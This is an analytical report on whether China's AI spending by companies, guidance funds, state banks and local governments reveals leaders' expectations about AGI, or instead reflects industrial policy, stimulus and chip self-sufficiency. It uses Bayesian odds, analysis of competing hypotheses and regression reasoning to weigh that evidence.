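# Telling belief in AGI apart from industrial policy, stimulus and self-sufficiency in Chinese AI spending

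## Who pays for AI in China, and what the dispute is about

China spends more on artificial intelligence than any country except the United States. Its internet companies, state-owned telecom operators, banks, investment funds and city governments invest in data centres, chips and AI start-ups, and their spending has grown very quickly since 2024. Foreign analysts often treat this spending as a sign of what China's leaders expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. They disagree about how reliable this sign is, because the spending also has more ordinary explanations: industrial policy, local officials' career incentives, a property slump and American export controls.

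The disagreement matters abroad because some American policy already assumes an answer. In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk noted that the US interior secretary was warning of an "AI arms race" and that calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" were growing. It pointed out that both assume China is also racing towards AGI. A government that believes its rival is racing will judge export controls, safety rules and the chances of an agreement differently from one that believes its rival is mostly modernising factories. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, questions whether the United States is in the right race.

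### Four beliefs about AGI

"Believing in AGI" can mean believing that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it would be decisive, or that one must reach it first. People conflate these beliefs, which affect a budget in quite different ways.

Someone who thinks AGI is possible but fifty years off has a reason to fund university research and not much else. Someone who thinks it is near may still expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did, with most of the gains going to whichever country uses it most widely. That person would pay for adoption. Someone who thinks AGI is decisive expects it to shift economic or military power so far that it outranks other uses of the money. A leader could believe AGI is possible, near and decisive and still not care about being first. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland's institute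 for emerging economies, cites a comparison in which Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. Following is cheaper than leading if a seven-month lag does little harm, so racing makes sense only to someone who thinks the runner-up loses.

ChinaTalk calls people "AGI-pilled" if they think AGI is possible, likely within years rather than decades, and therefore worth large investment. The dispute over Chinese spending is roughly about whether the leadership believes that AGI is likely within years and would be decisive enough to justify spending on it now. In this report, "AGI expectations" means that belief. The term doesn't cover the wish to be first, which needs separate evidence.

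People often confuse one belief about AGI with another. In ChinaTalk's staged debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, the Believer observes that prominent Chinese thinkers worry about existential risk from AGI, and reasons that nobody worries about a technology they don't believe in. But the worry only shows that these thinkers consider AGI possible and momentous. It doesn't show when they expect it to arrive.

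Some company founders talk freely about AGI, but they don't speak for the Politburo. ChinaTalk, which on the whole sided with the Skeptic in the debate, concluded that the question itself "assumes a monolith where none exists". Spending can at most show what the people who decided on it expected, so it helps to know who they were.

### Companies and telecom operators

Few estimates divide the total by payer, and two for 2025 conflict. Bank of America expected AI capital spending (money for lasting assets such as data centres, servers and chips) of 600 to 700 billion yuan, or $84 to 98 billion, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). It expected the government to supply as much as 400 billion yuan, which is more than half, and the big internet companies up to 172 billion. Telecom operators and special bonds, the debt that local governments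 issue for approved investment projects, would supply the rest. But China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* relays an estimate from a team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, in which the technology giants and the three telecom operators alone invest 490 billion yuan. Bank of America's upper figures leave at most 300 billion for those companies. The two teams probably counted different things as AI spending. The estimates can therefore be used to support either the claim that the state is the main payer or the claim that companies are.

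The company figures are at least getting better. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which the American research firm published in September 2026, covers 13 firms in four groups:

- the internet and cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the state-owned operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax
- the independent data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

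Rhodium expects Chinese AI capital spending to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, and to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It puts the Chinese build-out at 15 to 20% of the American one, which it estimates at around $800 billion this year. The rating agency Moody's gives similar estimates. According to Caixin's summary of its report, spending by China's leading technology companies will rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, while the six largest American cloud companies spend roughly six times as much. This agreement makes the estimated scale more credible, though both estimates must rely on many of the same company disclosures.

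Some of the doubling in one year is delayed buying by companies that couldn't get the chips they wanted in 2025, rather than a change of mind. Rhodium reports that Tencent's capital spending drifted down that year because the company had trouble getting AI chips. It says supply has since eased, with more chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and better access to Nvidia's H200.

Rhodium's figure of 932 billion yuan very likely includes spending by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Rhodium describes its sample as listed firms (loosely, since Huawei has no publicly traded shares), and ByteDance is neither listed nor among the 13 firms. But Rhodium also names ByteDance's enlarged plan as the largest contributor to this year's increase. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, so 932 billion would be hard to reach without another very large buyer.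 *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported a plan of more than 200 billion yuan for 2026, up from 160 billion in a draft of late 2025. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips.

The state-owned telecom operators plan to spend much less than ByteDance. China Mobile plans to spend 37.8 billion yuan on computing networks in 2026, up 62.4%, according to Ning's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. In its 2025 results, China Unicom (2026) said it would spend more than 35% of a budget of about 50 billion yuan on computing. China Telecom spent about a quarter of its 80.4 billion yuan on computing in 2025 and plans to increase that amount sharply. If China Telecom only matched its 2025 figure, the three operators would together spend about 75 billion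 yuan, well under half of what ByteDance plans to spend.

All three operators are also cutting their overall capital spending. China Telecom's falls by 9.2% to 73 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). None of the three increased its revenue by even 1% in 2025. They are moving money out of phone networks, which have stopped growing, and into the one line of business that is still growing. Telecom executives might well make this shift even if they had no opinion about AGI.

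### State funds and public budgets

Rhodium's survey leaves out most of the state. It covers the three operators, but not the guidance funds, the public budgets or the computing centres that local governments finance. It also omits unlisted labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chip factories are missing too, and Rhodium expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. The gaps are wide even among data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) points out that the country's largest tenant files no annual report with American regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed. It also found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

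The biggest omission is the guidance funds, which are investment funds that government bodies set up to draw other capital into industries the state has chosen. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that 2,178 of these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital at the end of 2024, and that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. The 7.7 trillion yuan is what backers have committed rather than what they have paid in, and it includes vehicles for ordinary infrastructure, so multiplying the two figures to get almost 2 trillion yuan would not show how much the state has put into AI.

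The funds with a narrower purpose are easier to measure. The central state invests in chips through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which raised 344 billion yuan in its third round in 2024. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, and later a venture fund of 100 billion yuan that covers quantum technology and biopharmaceuticals as well as AI.

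Start-ups depend on state money more than the totals suggest, because private investors are scarce. Private AI investment last year was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026). State-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money that Chinese venture funds raised in 2024, according to Wang.

A "private" lab may be partly state-owned, sometimes through several layers of ownership. The data firm WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of the Beijing company of Moonshot, a leading lab, to eighteen government bodies. The national pension fund held 7.4% and a district asset office 0.1%, and none of the eighteen was listed as a direct shareholder. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the Big Fund was leading the first outside investment in DeepSeek, though accounts of who led that round have since differed. A pension fund that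 holds part of a lab through another investor's partnership may have no view on AGI. The Big Fund usually invests in chips, so a decision to lead a round in a frontier lab would be more informative.

Public budgets are the least clear source of AI funding. Beijing set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, but that covers every field of research. Cities add their own schemes, such as Shenzhen's 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics. Local governments also pay through government venture funds. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* traces the money in these funds to taxes, land sales and state-owned partners, and finds that local governments often manage them. There seems to be no reliable national figure for what local governments spend on AI.

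### The Bank of China's trillion yuan

State banks are the remaining source of funds. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a large state-owned commercial bank, announced a plan to support the AI industry with more than 1 trillion yuan over five years. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported the plan under the headline *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*, but the bank had promised finance, most of which borrowers will have to repay.

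The Bank of China's *Corporate Social Responsibility Report* for 2024 describes "specialised financial support" for the whole industry chain, from basic inputs through research to applications. The support can be loans, equity, bonds, insurance or leasing. Chips, data, algorithms and computing centres all qualify. ChinaTalk found that AI combined with robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing or the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis also qualifies.

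ChinaTalk's Believer puts great weight on the launch. The main economic ministries attended, the head of the lab Zhipu helped to chair, and the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, said that large models were "profoundly shaping the global political and economic order". The Skeptic answers that the money comes to about $28 billion a year, is spread over the whole AI industry and several neighbouring ones, and passes through state banks, which are known for avoiding risk. The Skeptic has the stronger argument. The launch does show that AI was a high priority for the state, and the chairman did single out computing centres as a priority. But the terms also cover drones, which a lender that expected AGI within years would have little need to include.

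By the end of June 2025, the bank had more than 400 billion yuan of credit outstanding to over 2,300 companies in the AI chain, according to the Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*. A good part of that probably predates the AI plan, which was then only five months old, because a credit balance counts every loan not yet repaid, whenever the bank made it. In May 2026 the bank also pledged at least 1 trillion yuan to biomedicine for 2026 to 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). The sum and the number of years are the same as in the AI plan, and both plans run from the laboratory to the market. Two cases are too few to call this the bank's standard package, but they suggest that a pledge of this size need not mean Chinese leaders expect a technology to transform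 the balance of power by 2030.

Bank lending also can't simply be added to the other figures. If China Mobile borrows from the Bank of China to build a data centre, the operator's capital spending and the bank's plan both include the same money. This overlap is likely to grow as companies need more outside money, which Chinese AI firms raise mainly from shareholders and banks. By Rhodium's count, the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

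### The other reasons to spend

Industrial policy is the oldest of the rival explanations. China was steering state capital into favoured industries such as solar panels and electric cars well before ChatGPT. Once Beijing had named AI a strategic technology in 2017, it could fund AI the same way, even if no top leader had formed a view on AGI.

Local officials invest partly to win promotion. They change posts every three to five years, as Wang describes, and want investments that show measurable results before their next review, such as a finished computing centre.

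Stimulus is a third possible motive, since building data centres can replace some of the investment China lost when its property market fell. In August 2025, a planning official promised more state investment in major AI projects, and officials and experts argued for it on the grounds of consumption and growth (Tan and Ouyang, 2025, *AI set for greater policy support*).

The last is self-sufficiency, the wish to do without American chips. The government wants a secure and reliable supply of core AI technology by 2027, according to Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026). *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German research institute MERICS, finds that the heaviest state support goes to semiconductors. Feng reports that ByteDance, a private company, is also spending a larger share of its budget on domestic chips, partly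 to heed Beijing's call.

ChinaTalk's two debaters also disagree about chip spending. The Believer points to the Big Fund's third round, worth some $47 billion, as a sign that China is going all in. The Skeptic replies that narrower economic or military concerns could justify the same sum.

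## Why spending by itself says little about belief

What a government or company spends on AI depends on what it expects AI to become, what else it wants from the money, and what it can afford and obtain. The total alone doesn't reveal the expectation, because a spender with a weak belief in AGI and strong other motives can spend as much as one with a strong belief and weak other motives. A more accurate figure for the Big Fund therefore wouldn't settle the argument between ChinaTalk's debaters, who already accept the same figure.

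### Belief, motive and ability

Suppose a ministry is considering a computing programme that costs 100 billion yuan. Let p be the probability it gives to AGI arriving soon enough for the programme to matter, V what the programme would be worth in that case, and M what it is worth anyway, through construction work, say, or independence from American chips. If the ministry has the money and can get the chips, it builds when

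pV + M ≥ 100

As an invented example, suppose one ministry puts p at 30% and V at 400 billion yuan, and cares about nothing else. It values the programme at 120 billion yuan and builds. A second ministry uses the same V and puts p at only 1%, but it also expects 110 billion yuan of ordinary benefits. It values the programme at 114 billion yuan and also builds, and its construction site looks the same as the first ministry's.

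A third ministry sees no ordinary benefits and thinks AGI very unlikely, at 3%, but believes the programme would be worth 4,000 billion yuan if AGI did arrive. It therefore values the programme at 120 billion yuan, the same as the first ministry does. It spends as though it expected AGI, but the spending is insurance in case AGI arrives. Because only the product of p and V affects its valuation, we can't tell from its decision which of the two is large.

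*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this difficulty with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players often offer half, and experimenters had read this as a taste for fairness. Manski calculated the offers of six hypothetical kinds of player, who were either selfish or fair-minded and held one of three expectations about how readily the other side accepts. With $100 to divide, a selfish player who expects even low offers to succeed fairly often gives $25, while selfish players with the two more pessimistic expectations give $50. Fair-minded players give $50 under two of the expectations and $67 under the other. Four of the six kinds therefore offer $50, and two of those four are purely selfish.

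Even betting, the textbook way of revealing a belief, has this flaw. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is ill. The bets she would take on his recovery depend on how likely she thinks it is, but also on how much money would matter to her if he died. Her bets reveal her belief only if one assumes that money is worth the same to her either way. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and that he would live with it until something better turned up. Assuming a constant value of money looks especially doubtful for a leadership weighing AGI, because having or lacking a decisive technology is supposed to change what everything else is worth.

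Manski's remedy was to ask people directly for their probabilities. Nobody can survey the Politburo, so foreign analysts rely on documents and speeches, which are also imperfect evidence of belief.

American spending is hard to interpret for the same reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing in AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast of transformative AI. But it acknowledges that a company might also spend heavily as insurance, without thinking such AI is imminent, because falling behind a rival that got there first would be catastrophic. It adds that a handful of very rich companies may have few other attractive investments.

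A company's spending can also change with its ability to buy computing power, even if its beliefs stay the same. Tencent's chip shortage in 2025, for example, doesn't suggest that it lost faith in AI. When memory chips become more expensive, a company can spend more without getting more computing power than it had planned.

International comparisons also need to account for how much a company is able to spend. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer cites Alibaba's pledge of more than 380 billion yuan over three years, which exceeds the company's capital spending over the previous decade. The Skeptic converts the pledge to $17.5 billion a year and compares it with the $77.8 billion that Amazon spent in 2024. Both calculations are correct. But the pledge shows only that Alibaba changed course, not why, and most companies would spend less than Amazon whatever they believed. A more useful figure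 would be the share of the money and chips available to Alibaba that it chose to commit.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Spending is still evidence of belief, and probability theory offers a way to say how strong it is. Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability after learning something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives several versions, of which the simplest to use is in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

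new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio is far above or far below one.

Suppose an analyst starts out 20% confident that the Chinese leadership expects AGI. The probabilities in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates about China.

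| Observation | Probability if the leadership holds AGI expectations | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new state AI fund | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| One project gathers a very large share of the country's chips | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| No such project appears | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 15% |

In whole numbers, the first row describes 1,000 hypothetical leaderships, of which 200 hold AGI expectations and 800 don't. A new fund appears under 180 of the 200 and 640 of the 800. Of the 820 leaderships with a new fund, 180, or 22%, hold AGI expectations. Seeing a fund should therefore raise an analyst's estimate only from 20% to 22%, even if the fund is worth 60 billion yuan and makes headlines abroad.

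Both probabilities in that row are high because a leadership that expects AGI still has the ordinary motives for spending. A Politburo convinced that AGI would arrive by 2030 would still have a property slump and a shortage of American chips, and its provincial officials would still want promotion. Most of the reasons the first figure is as high as 90% are also reasons the second is as high as 80%.

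Intelligence analysts have a procedure for spotting evidence that fits several explanations. Heuer (1999) describes it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for use inside the CIA. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst draws a grid with the rival explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each explanation. The chapter compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. The usual mistake is to start from a favourite explanation and collect whatever fits it, because most of that evidence will fit the rivals too. A list of Chinese AI funds compiled by someone who already thinks China is racing has this weakness.

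The evidence in the second row of the table greatly raises the analyst's estimate because the ordinary motives would rarely lead to such a project. Officials seeking promotion want a computing centre in their own city, and stimulus works through building in many places. Neither gives anyone a reason to put most of the country's best chips at one site. But the result depends heavily on the 2% chance of seeing such a project without belief. If military planning, or a campaign to prove that Chinese chips work at scale, might also lead to one, the figure could be 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and the analyst would end up at 43% instead of 79%. How often such evidence would appear without belief matters at least as much as how well it fits belief, which is what people usually argue about.

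The third row shows why the absence of a giant project is much weaker evidence than its presence would be. Leaders who expect AGI might leave the work to companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek, fail to get the chips, or build in secret. In his chapter, Heuer advises analysts to note what is missing as well as what is there, and to ask whether a missing sign didn't occur, couldn't be observed, was hidden, or went unnoticed because nobody looked.

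In a ChinaTalk debate, the Believer says China has no clusters of 100,000 chips because American export controls keep the chips out. The Skeptic blames a lack of belief in AGI instead, arguing that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 by some estimates, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small and often underused sites.

How much an analyst should infer from a missing project depends on whether the leadership could have assembled enough chips. Suppose there is an even chance that it could. With enough chips, a leadership with AGI expectations would build the project 60% of the time, and one without them 4% of the time. Without enough chips, neither would build it. Averaged over both cases, these assumptions give the table's 30% and 2%. An analyst who saw no project and learned that the chips were available should lower the probability that the leadership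 has AGI expectations from 20% to about 9%. If the analyst learned that the chips weren't available, the probability should stay at 20%, because neither kind of leadership would have built the project.

The existence of the Skeptic's million chips doesn't quite establish that they were available to pool, since they had many owners and no single buyer could choose to combine them. The state probably could have forced the owners to pool them, at some loss to the companies and cities that had bought them, so the scattering is some evidence against AGI expectations in Beijing. It is weaker evidence about the companies, which had no power to requisition anyone else's chips.

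The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who start from different places can still use the same likelihood ratios. Someone who began at 50% would move to 53% after seeing the fund, or to 94% after seeing the giant project. Someone who began at 5% would move to just under 6% after seeing the fund, or to 44% after seeing the project. The fund leaves the two about as far apart as before, which may be why years of spending announcements have done little to settle the dispute.

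### Ten copies of one signal

Weak evidence can add up if there is enough of it. Ten observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, multiply to a ratio of about 3.2, which raises a probability of 20% to about 45%. An analyst who finds ten new city AI funds might reason this way and conclude that Beijing is nearly as likely as not to expect AGI.

The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the leadership expects AGI, seeing one fund doesn't make another more or less likely. City funds aren't independent in this sense if they all follow the same central document. Suppose Beijing calls for AI investment, which is 90% likely if the leadership expects AGI and 80% likely if it doesn't, and ten cities set up funds because of that call. The cities are equally likely to comply whether the call came from a belief in AGI or from a wish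 to modernise factories, so their compliance cancels out of the likelihood ratio, leaving only the ratio for the call itself. The correct answer is therefore still 22%, and would be the same with a hundred city funds.

Chinese cities copy central government policies more than they used to. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents. Before 2013, about ten prefectures (the tier of cities below the provinces) took up a typical new central policy within three years. That number has since nearly tripled, and the wording of local versions has become about twice as similar to the central text. Promotions have also shifted from officials who devise their own policies to those who carry out central ones. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, found that the link between the industries chosen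 for support by the central government and by cities was mostly too weak to detect before 2013 and clearly positive afterwards. These results cover policies up to 2020, before the present AI boom, so they show that cities tend to copy, but not how many of today's AI funds are copies.

Luo and colleagues trace 82% of the Chinese policies they identified to local governments. But an AI fund that a city sets up on its own initiative is very weak evidence of what the Politburo believes, even if it shows something about the city's mayor, so treating such funds as independent doesn't justify the count of ten. Local funds would add up as evidence about the central leadership only if officials in different cities had separately learned what it privately thought and acted on that.

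After the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023, Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong all announced AGI initiatives, which ChinaTalk's Believer cites as a sign of a wider shift. But if the three governments were responding to the Politburo's statement, their initiatives provide almost no further evidence of what the Politburo meant.

### A regression across provinces

A researcher might hope to get round these problems by comparing provinces, which differ in how badly they need growth, how hard their officials compete and how much they suffer from American sanctions. The usual tool is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. A simple version would be

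AI spending = a × growth shortfall + b × promotion pressure + c × exposure to sanctions + province effect + year effect + error

with one observation for each province in each year. Growth shortfall could be the gap between a province's growth target and what it achieved the year before. Promotion pressure could depend on how soon its leaders face their next review. Exposure to sanctions needs more care. If it only measured how far local industry relied on American chips before the controls, it would never change, and the province effect would swallow it. The researcher would have to multiply it by some measure of how strict the controls were in each year.

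The province effect is a separate constant for each province. It controls for lasting differences between provinces, such as Beijing's universities or cheap electricity in the west. The year effect is a constant for each year, shared by all provinces, and controls for anything that affected them all equally that year.

With good data, the coefficients a, b and c could show whether a province spends more on AI when its growth falls short, when its leaders are up for review, or when sanctions affect it more. But the regression alone would not be enough, because Beijing may send its most ambitious officials to provinces it has already chosen for AI projects. Spending that Beijing had planned anyway would then look like an effect of promotion pressure. Fang and colleagues ran much the same kind of regression on cities' choice of industries, with effects for city, industry and year, and called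 the results only descriptive for a similar reason.

The leadership's belief about AGI, by contrast, is the same for every province in a given year. Suppose the leadership becomes convinced in 2027 that AGI is near, and each of China's 31 provincial-level governments spends 10 billion yuan more as a result. National spending rises by 310 billion yuan, but the gaps between provinces don't change. Because the coefficients are estimated from those gaps, the whole increase goes into the year effect for 2027, and the regression can't separate it from the effects of that year's interest rates, chip prices and news from American labs.

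Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, explain it with American government spending. If a national increase in spending raises local spending more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, comparing the two states shows how much local spending helps a local economy. But the increase may also push up interest rates in both states. The comparison misses this, so it can't show the effect on the whole country.

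More detailed regional data wouldn't help much. Replacing the 31 provinces with 333 prefectures or 2,853 counties could give more precise estimates of local motives, but there would still be only one central government belief per year. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (Ablay, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about studying how firms respond to monetary policy, where a larger number of firms "does not create additional realizations of the aggregate shock".

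Dropping the year effect would hide the problem without solving it, because the researcher would then be comparing a few years in which several possible causes overlapped. The property slump began in 2021, and broad US controls on advanced chips and the release of ChatGPT came within two months of each other in late 2022. A later rise in spending could be a response to any of the three.

Matthes and colleagues do offer a way to recover national effects, but it requires further assumptions. The researcher must know beforehand how much more strongly a national change affects some places than others, and can then look for that pattern in the data. In the Chinese case, this would mean knowing how much more a rise in the leadership's AGI expectations adds to AI spending in Beijing than in Gansu, which nobody knows. Even a good guess might not be enough, because the method also has to separate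 belief from other national changes. The places that would respond most to belief, with their AI labs and chip designers, are probably also those that export controls affect most, so either rising AGI expectations or export controls could widen the gap between Beijing and Gansu.

The regression also can't rule out belief in AGI as a major reason for Chinese AI spending, even if local motives explain nearly all the differences between provinces. It could account for almost every one of those differences in a year when a change of mind in Beijing had doubled spending in all the provinces.

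Comparing kinds of spending looks more promising than comparing places. Fang and colleagues could estimate how cities respond to central policy because the central government supports some industries and not others in the same year, so the effect of its policy can be separated from changes that affect all industries that year. Buyers who believe in AGI should likewise favour some purchases, such as very large training clusters, over others, such as factory robots. That would help only where buyers have no other motive to favour the same purchases.

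## How government guidance funds turn a priority into investments

Guidance funds buy stakes in companies, but the leaders who set China's priorities rarely choose which ones. State money usually passes through several investors before it reaches a start-up, and most of them add their own conditions. An investment that a believer in AGI would favour may therefore not reflect the leaders' views.

### From Beijing to a start-up

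Wang explains that when a five-year plan or the official summary of a high-level meeting includes a phrase such as "strategic emerging industries", fund managers use it to filter new investments. Provincial and city governments then adjust the mandates of their own funds to match. Fund managers and local officials learn from the phrase which industries Beijing favours, but not necessarily why it chose them or how soon it expects results.

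The 100-billion-yuan national venture fund, which the central planning agency and the finance ministry launched in 2025, has a typical structure. A national company puts money into three regional funds, one each for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The regional funds put money into smaller sub-funds, which private venture capital firms usually manage, and the sub-funds buy shares in start-ups.

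National managers decide which funds below them receive money. They delegate because private firms know the industries better, and because state money is supposed to attract other investment. The national venture fund's 100 billion yuan, for example, is meant to mobilise a trillion. Some national managers still keep a veto or ask to see every decision. On paper, they can wait 15 to 20 years for a return. In April 2024 the Politburo called for more of this "patient capital", meaning money that can stay invested through economic cycles and despite failed projects.

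Official evaluations of guidance funds give more weight to policy goals than to profit. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) describes the scoring system that the planning agency introduced in 2018. While a fund is still investing, half of its score depends on "policy performance", which covers how much capital it attracts and whether that capital goes to favoured sectors. The rest depends on how well the fund is managed and on its credit record. Financial returns don't count until the fund matures, and then make up only 20% of the score. A manager can therefore score well by investing in AI companies, whether or not anyone involved expects AGI.

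Local governments often add their own money as funding passes down to companies. They attach a reinvestment requirement, which obliges a company to bring capital back to the local economy in some form. Wang reports that companies often give up longer-term plans to meet this requirement with something tangible. Officials who will move to another post in three to five years want results before they leave. Many also help choose investments. In a 2019 survey that Wei and colleagues cite, government finance departments or state-asset bodies had the final say in 29% of guidance funds and sat on the investment committee in 25%.

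The sub-fund's private manager then picks the start-up, and has its own investors who want their money back. Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and it has become harder to sell shares by taking a company public. Managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which force a company to buy back an investor's stake with interest if it misses a revenue or valuation target, or a deadline for going public. Wang finds such clauses in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors only six months to use the clause after a company misses its target, so a manager who might have preferred to wait has a reason to demand the money at once.

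Money that could have stayed invested for 20 years at the national level therefore reaches the start-up on terms that require returns in three to five years. A short horizon isn't by itself evidence against AGI expectations, since someone who thinks AGI is likely within years might accept five. It matters more which companies can meet the conditions. A firm that sells inspection software to factories has a fair chance of hitting a revenue target, but a lab that spends most of its money on research may miss the target even if the research goes well, and then it owes its investors a refund. The clauses therefore push money towards companies like the software firm, whatever the national managers believe about AGI.

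### Targets, commitments and money spent

Fund announcements can refer to three different sums. The target is what a fund's founders hope to raise, committed capital is what its backers have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have handed over. A fund may hold paid-in money for years before investing it.

| | Target | Committed | Paid in or invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, end of 2024 | no figure | 7.7 trillion yuan | unknown |
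| The same, without infrastructure partnerships | 10.39 trillion yuan | 6.44 trillion yuan | unknown |
| National AI fund, January 2025 | no figure | 60 billion yuan | total unknown |
| National venture fund, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan, including other investors' money | 100 billion yuan | more than 25 deals, value unknown |

The figures in the first two rows are from the research firm Zero2IPO, as cited by Wang. Excluding the infrastructure partnerships, the funds had commitments for 62% of their target.

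Even the committed total may be too high, because it adds up the registered capital of every fund. If one guidance fund invests in another, the same yuan can be counted twice. The three regional funds under the 100-billion-yuan national venture fund each have roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan of registered capital. Their combined capital exceeds the national fund's, so it must include other investors' money, but adding the two levels would still count the national contribution twice. The 60-billion-yuan AI fund has the same problem, since part of its money came from the third round of the Big Fund.

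Wei and colleagues examined how much of the promised money guidance funds had raised, using Zero2IPO's database and interviews with five people in Beijing who knew the funds. By 2021 China had 1,849 guidance funds with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan. Only 26% had reached their target, and only 34% had made even one investment in a company or another fund. An earlier count by Zero2IPO, for 2019, found that the funds had raised about 4 trillion yuan against a target of around 10 trillion.

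One reason was that the best private investors stayed away. They could raise money elsewhere and disliked being told where to invest it. Local governments typically expected private partners to put in two or three times as much as the guidance fund did, but in 2016 the national auditors found that private capital made up only 15% of what a sample of 235 funds had raised. An interviewee also said that local governments liked to boast about a fund's target but were reluctant to spend, because they could be accused of losing state assets if an investment went bad. A large announced fund can thus be poor evidence of spending, and even poorer evidence of belief in AGI.

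The poor inland province of Guizhou is an example. In 2016 its capital, Guiyang, and a state-backed insurance fund set up a big-data fund that was supposed to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader behind the big-data plan, moved to Chongqing in July 2017. Wei and colleagues could find no investments made by the fund as of 2021. Guizhou also had few businesses that needed big-data services, so the fund might have struggled even if Chen had stayed.

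CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reached a more balanced verdict in 2021 after studying hundreds of Chinese-language sources. It judged many guidance funds badly designed and badly run, and the model often inefficient. But it found that the funds had advantages over older kinds of industrial policy and were "unquestionably helping mobilize money" for favoured industries. Wei and colleagues found that completion rates had begun to recover after 2018, so today's funds may be doing better than the 2021 figures in their study indicate.

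### What the funds bought before 2024

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to trace the money. It combines two venture capital databases with China's company register and follows shareholdings from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers, including 6,514 intermediate funds. This links more than 90% of the money to 45,419 companies that make or sell something. About 73% of the money went through intermediate funds rather than directly to companies.

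Beraja and colleagues describe their best-known figure, $912 billion, in one place as money invested over a decade and in another as guidance funds' total capital by mid-2023. The second seems more likely, because the figure is close to the $1.1 trillion in commitments that the funds had a year and a half later. The researchers separately count $184 billion that reached 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

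The study defines AI firms broadly. It counted 1.4 million in China by searching the business descriptions in the company register for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", so a company that automates packing lines could qualify. The study is probably the source of the claim that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital goes to AI. CSET had earlier estimated that in 2018 the funds put at most some billions of dollars a year into private AI companies, and warned that even this might be too high. The study's total of $184 billion over 24 years averages about $8 billion a year, but the funds' AI investment has grown steadily since 2015, so the later years must have been well above that. Differences in what counts as AI probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

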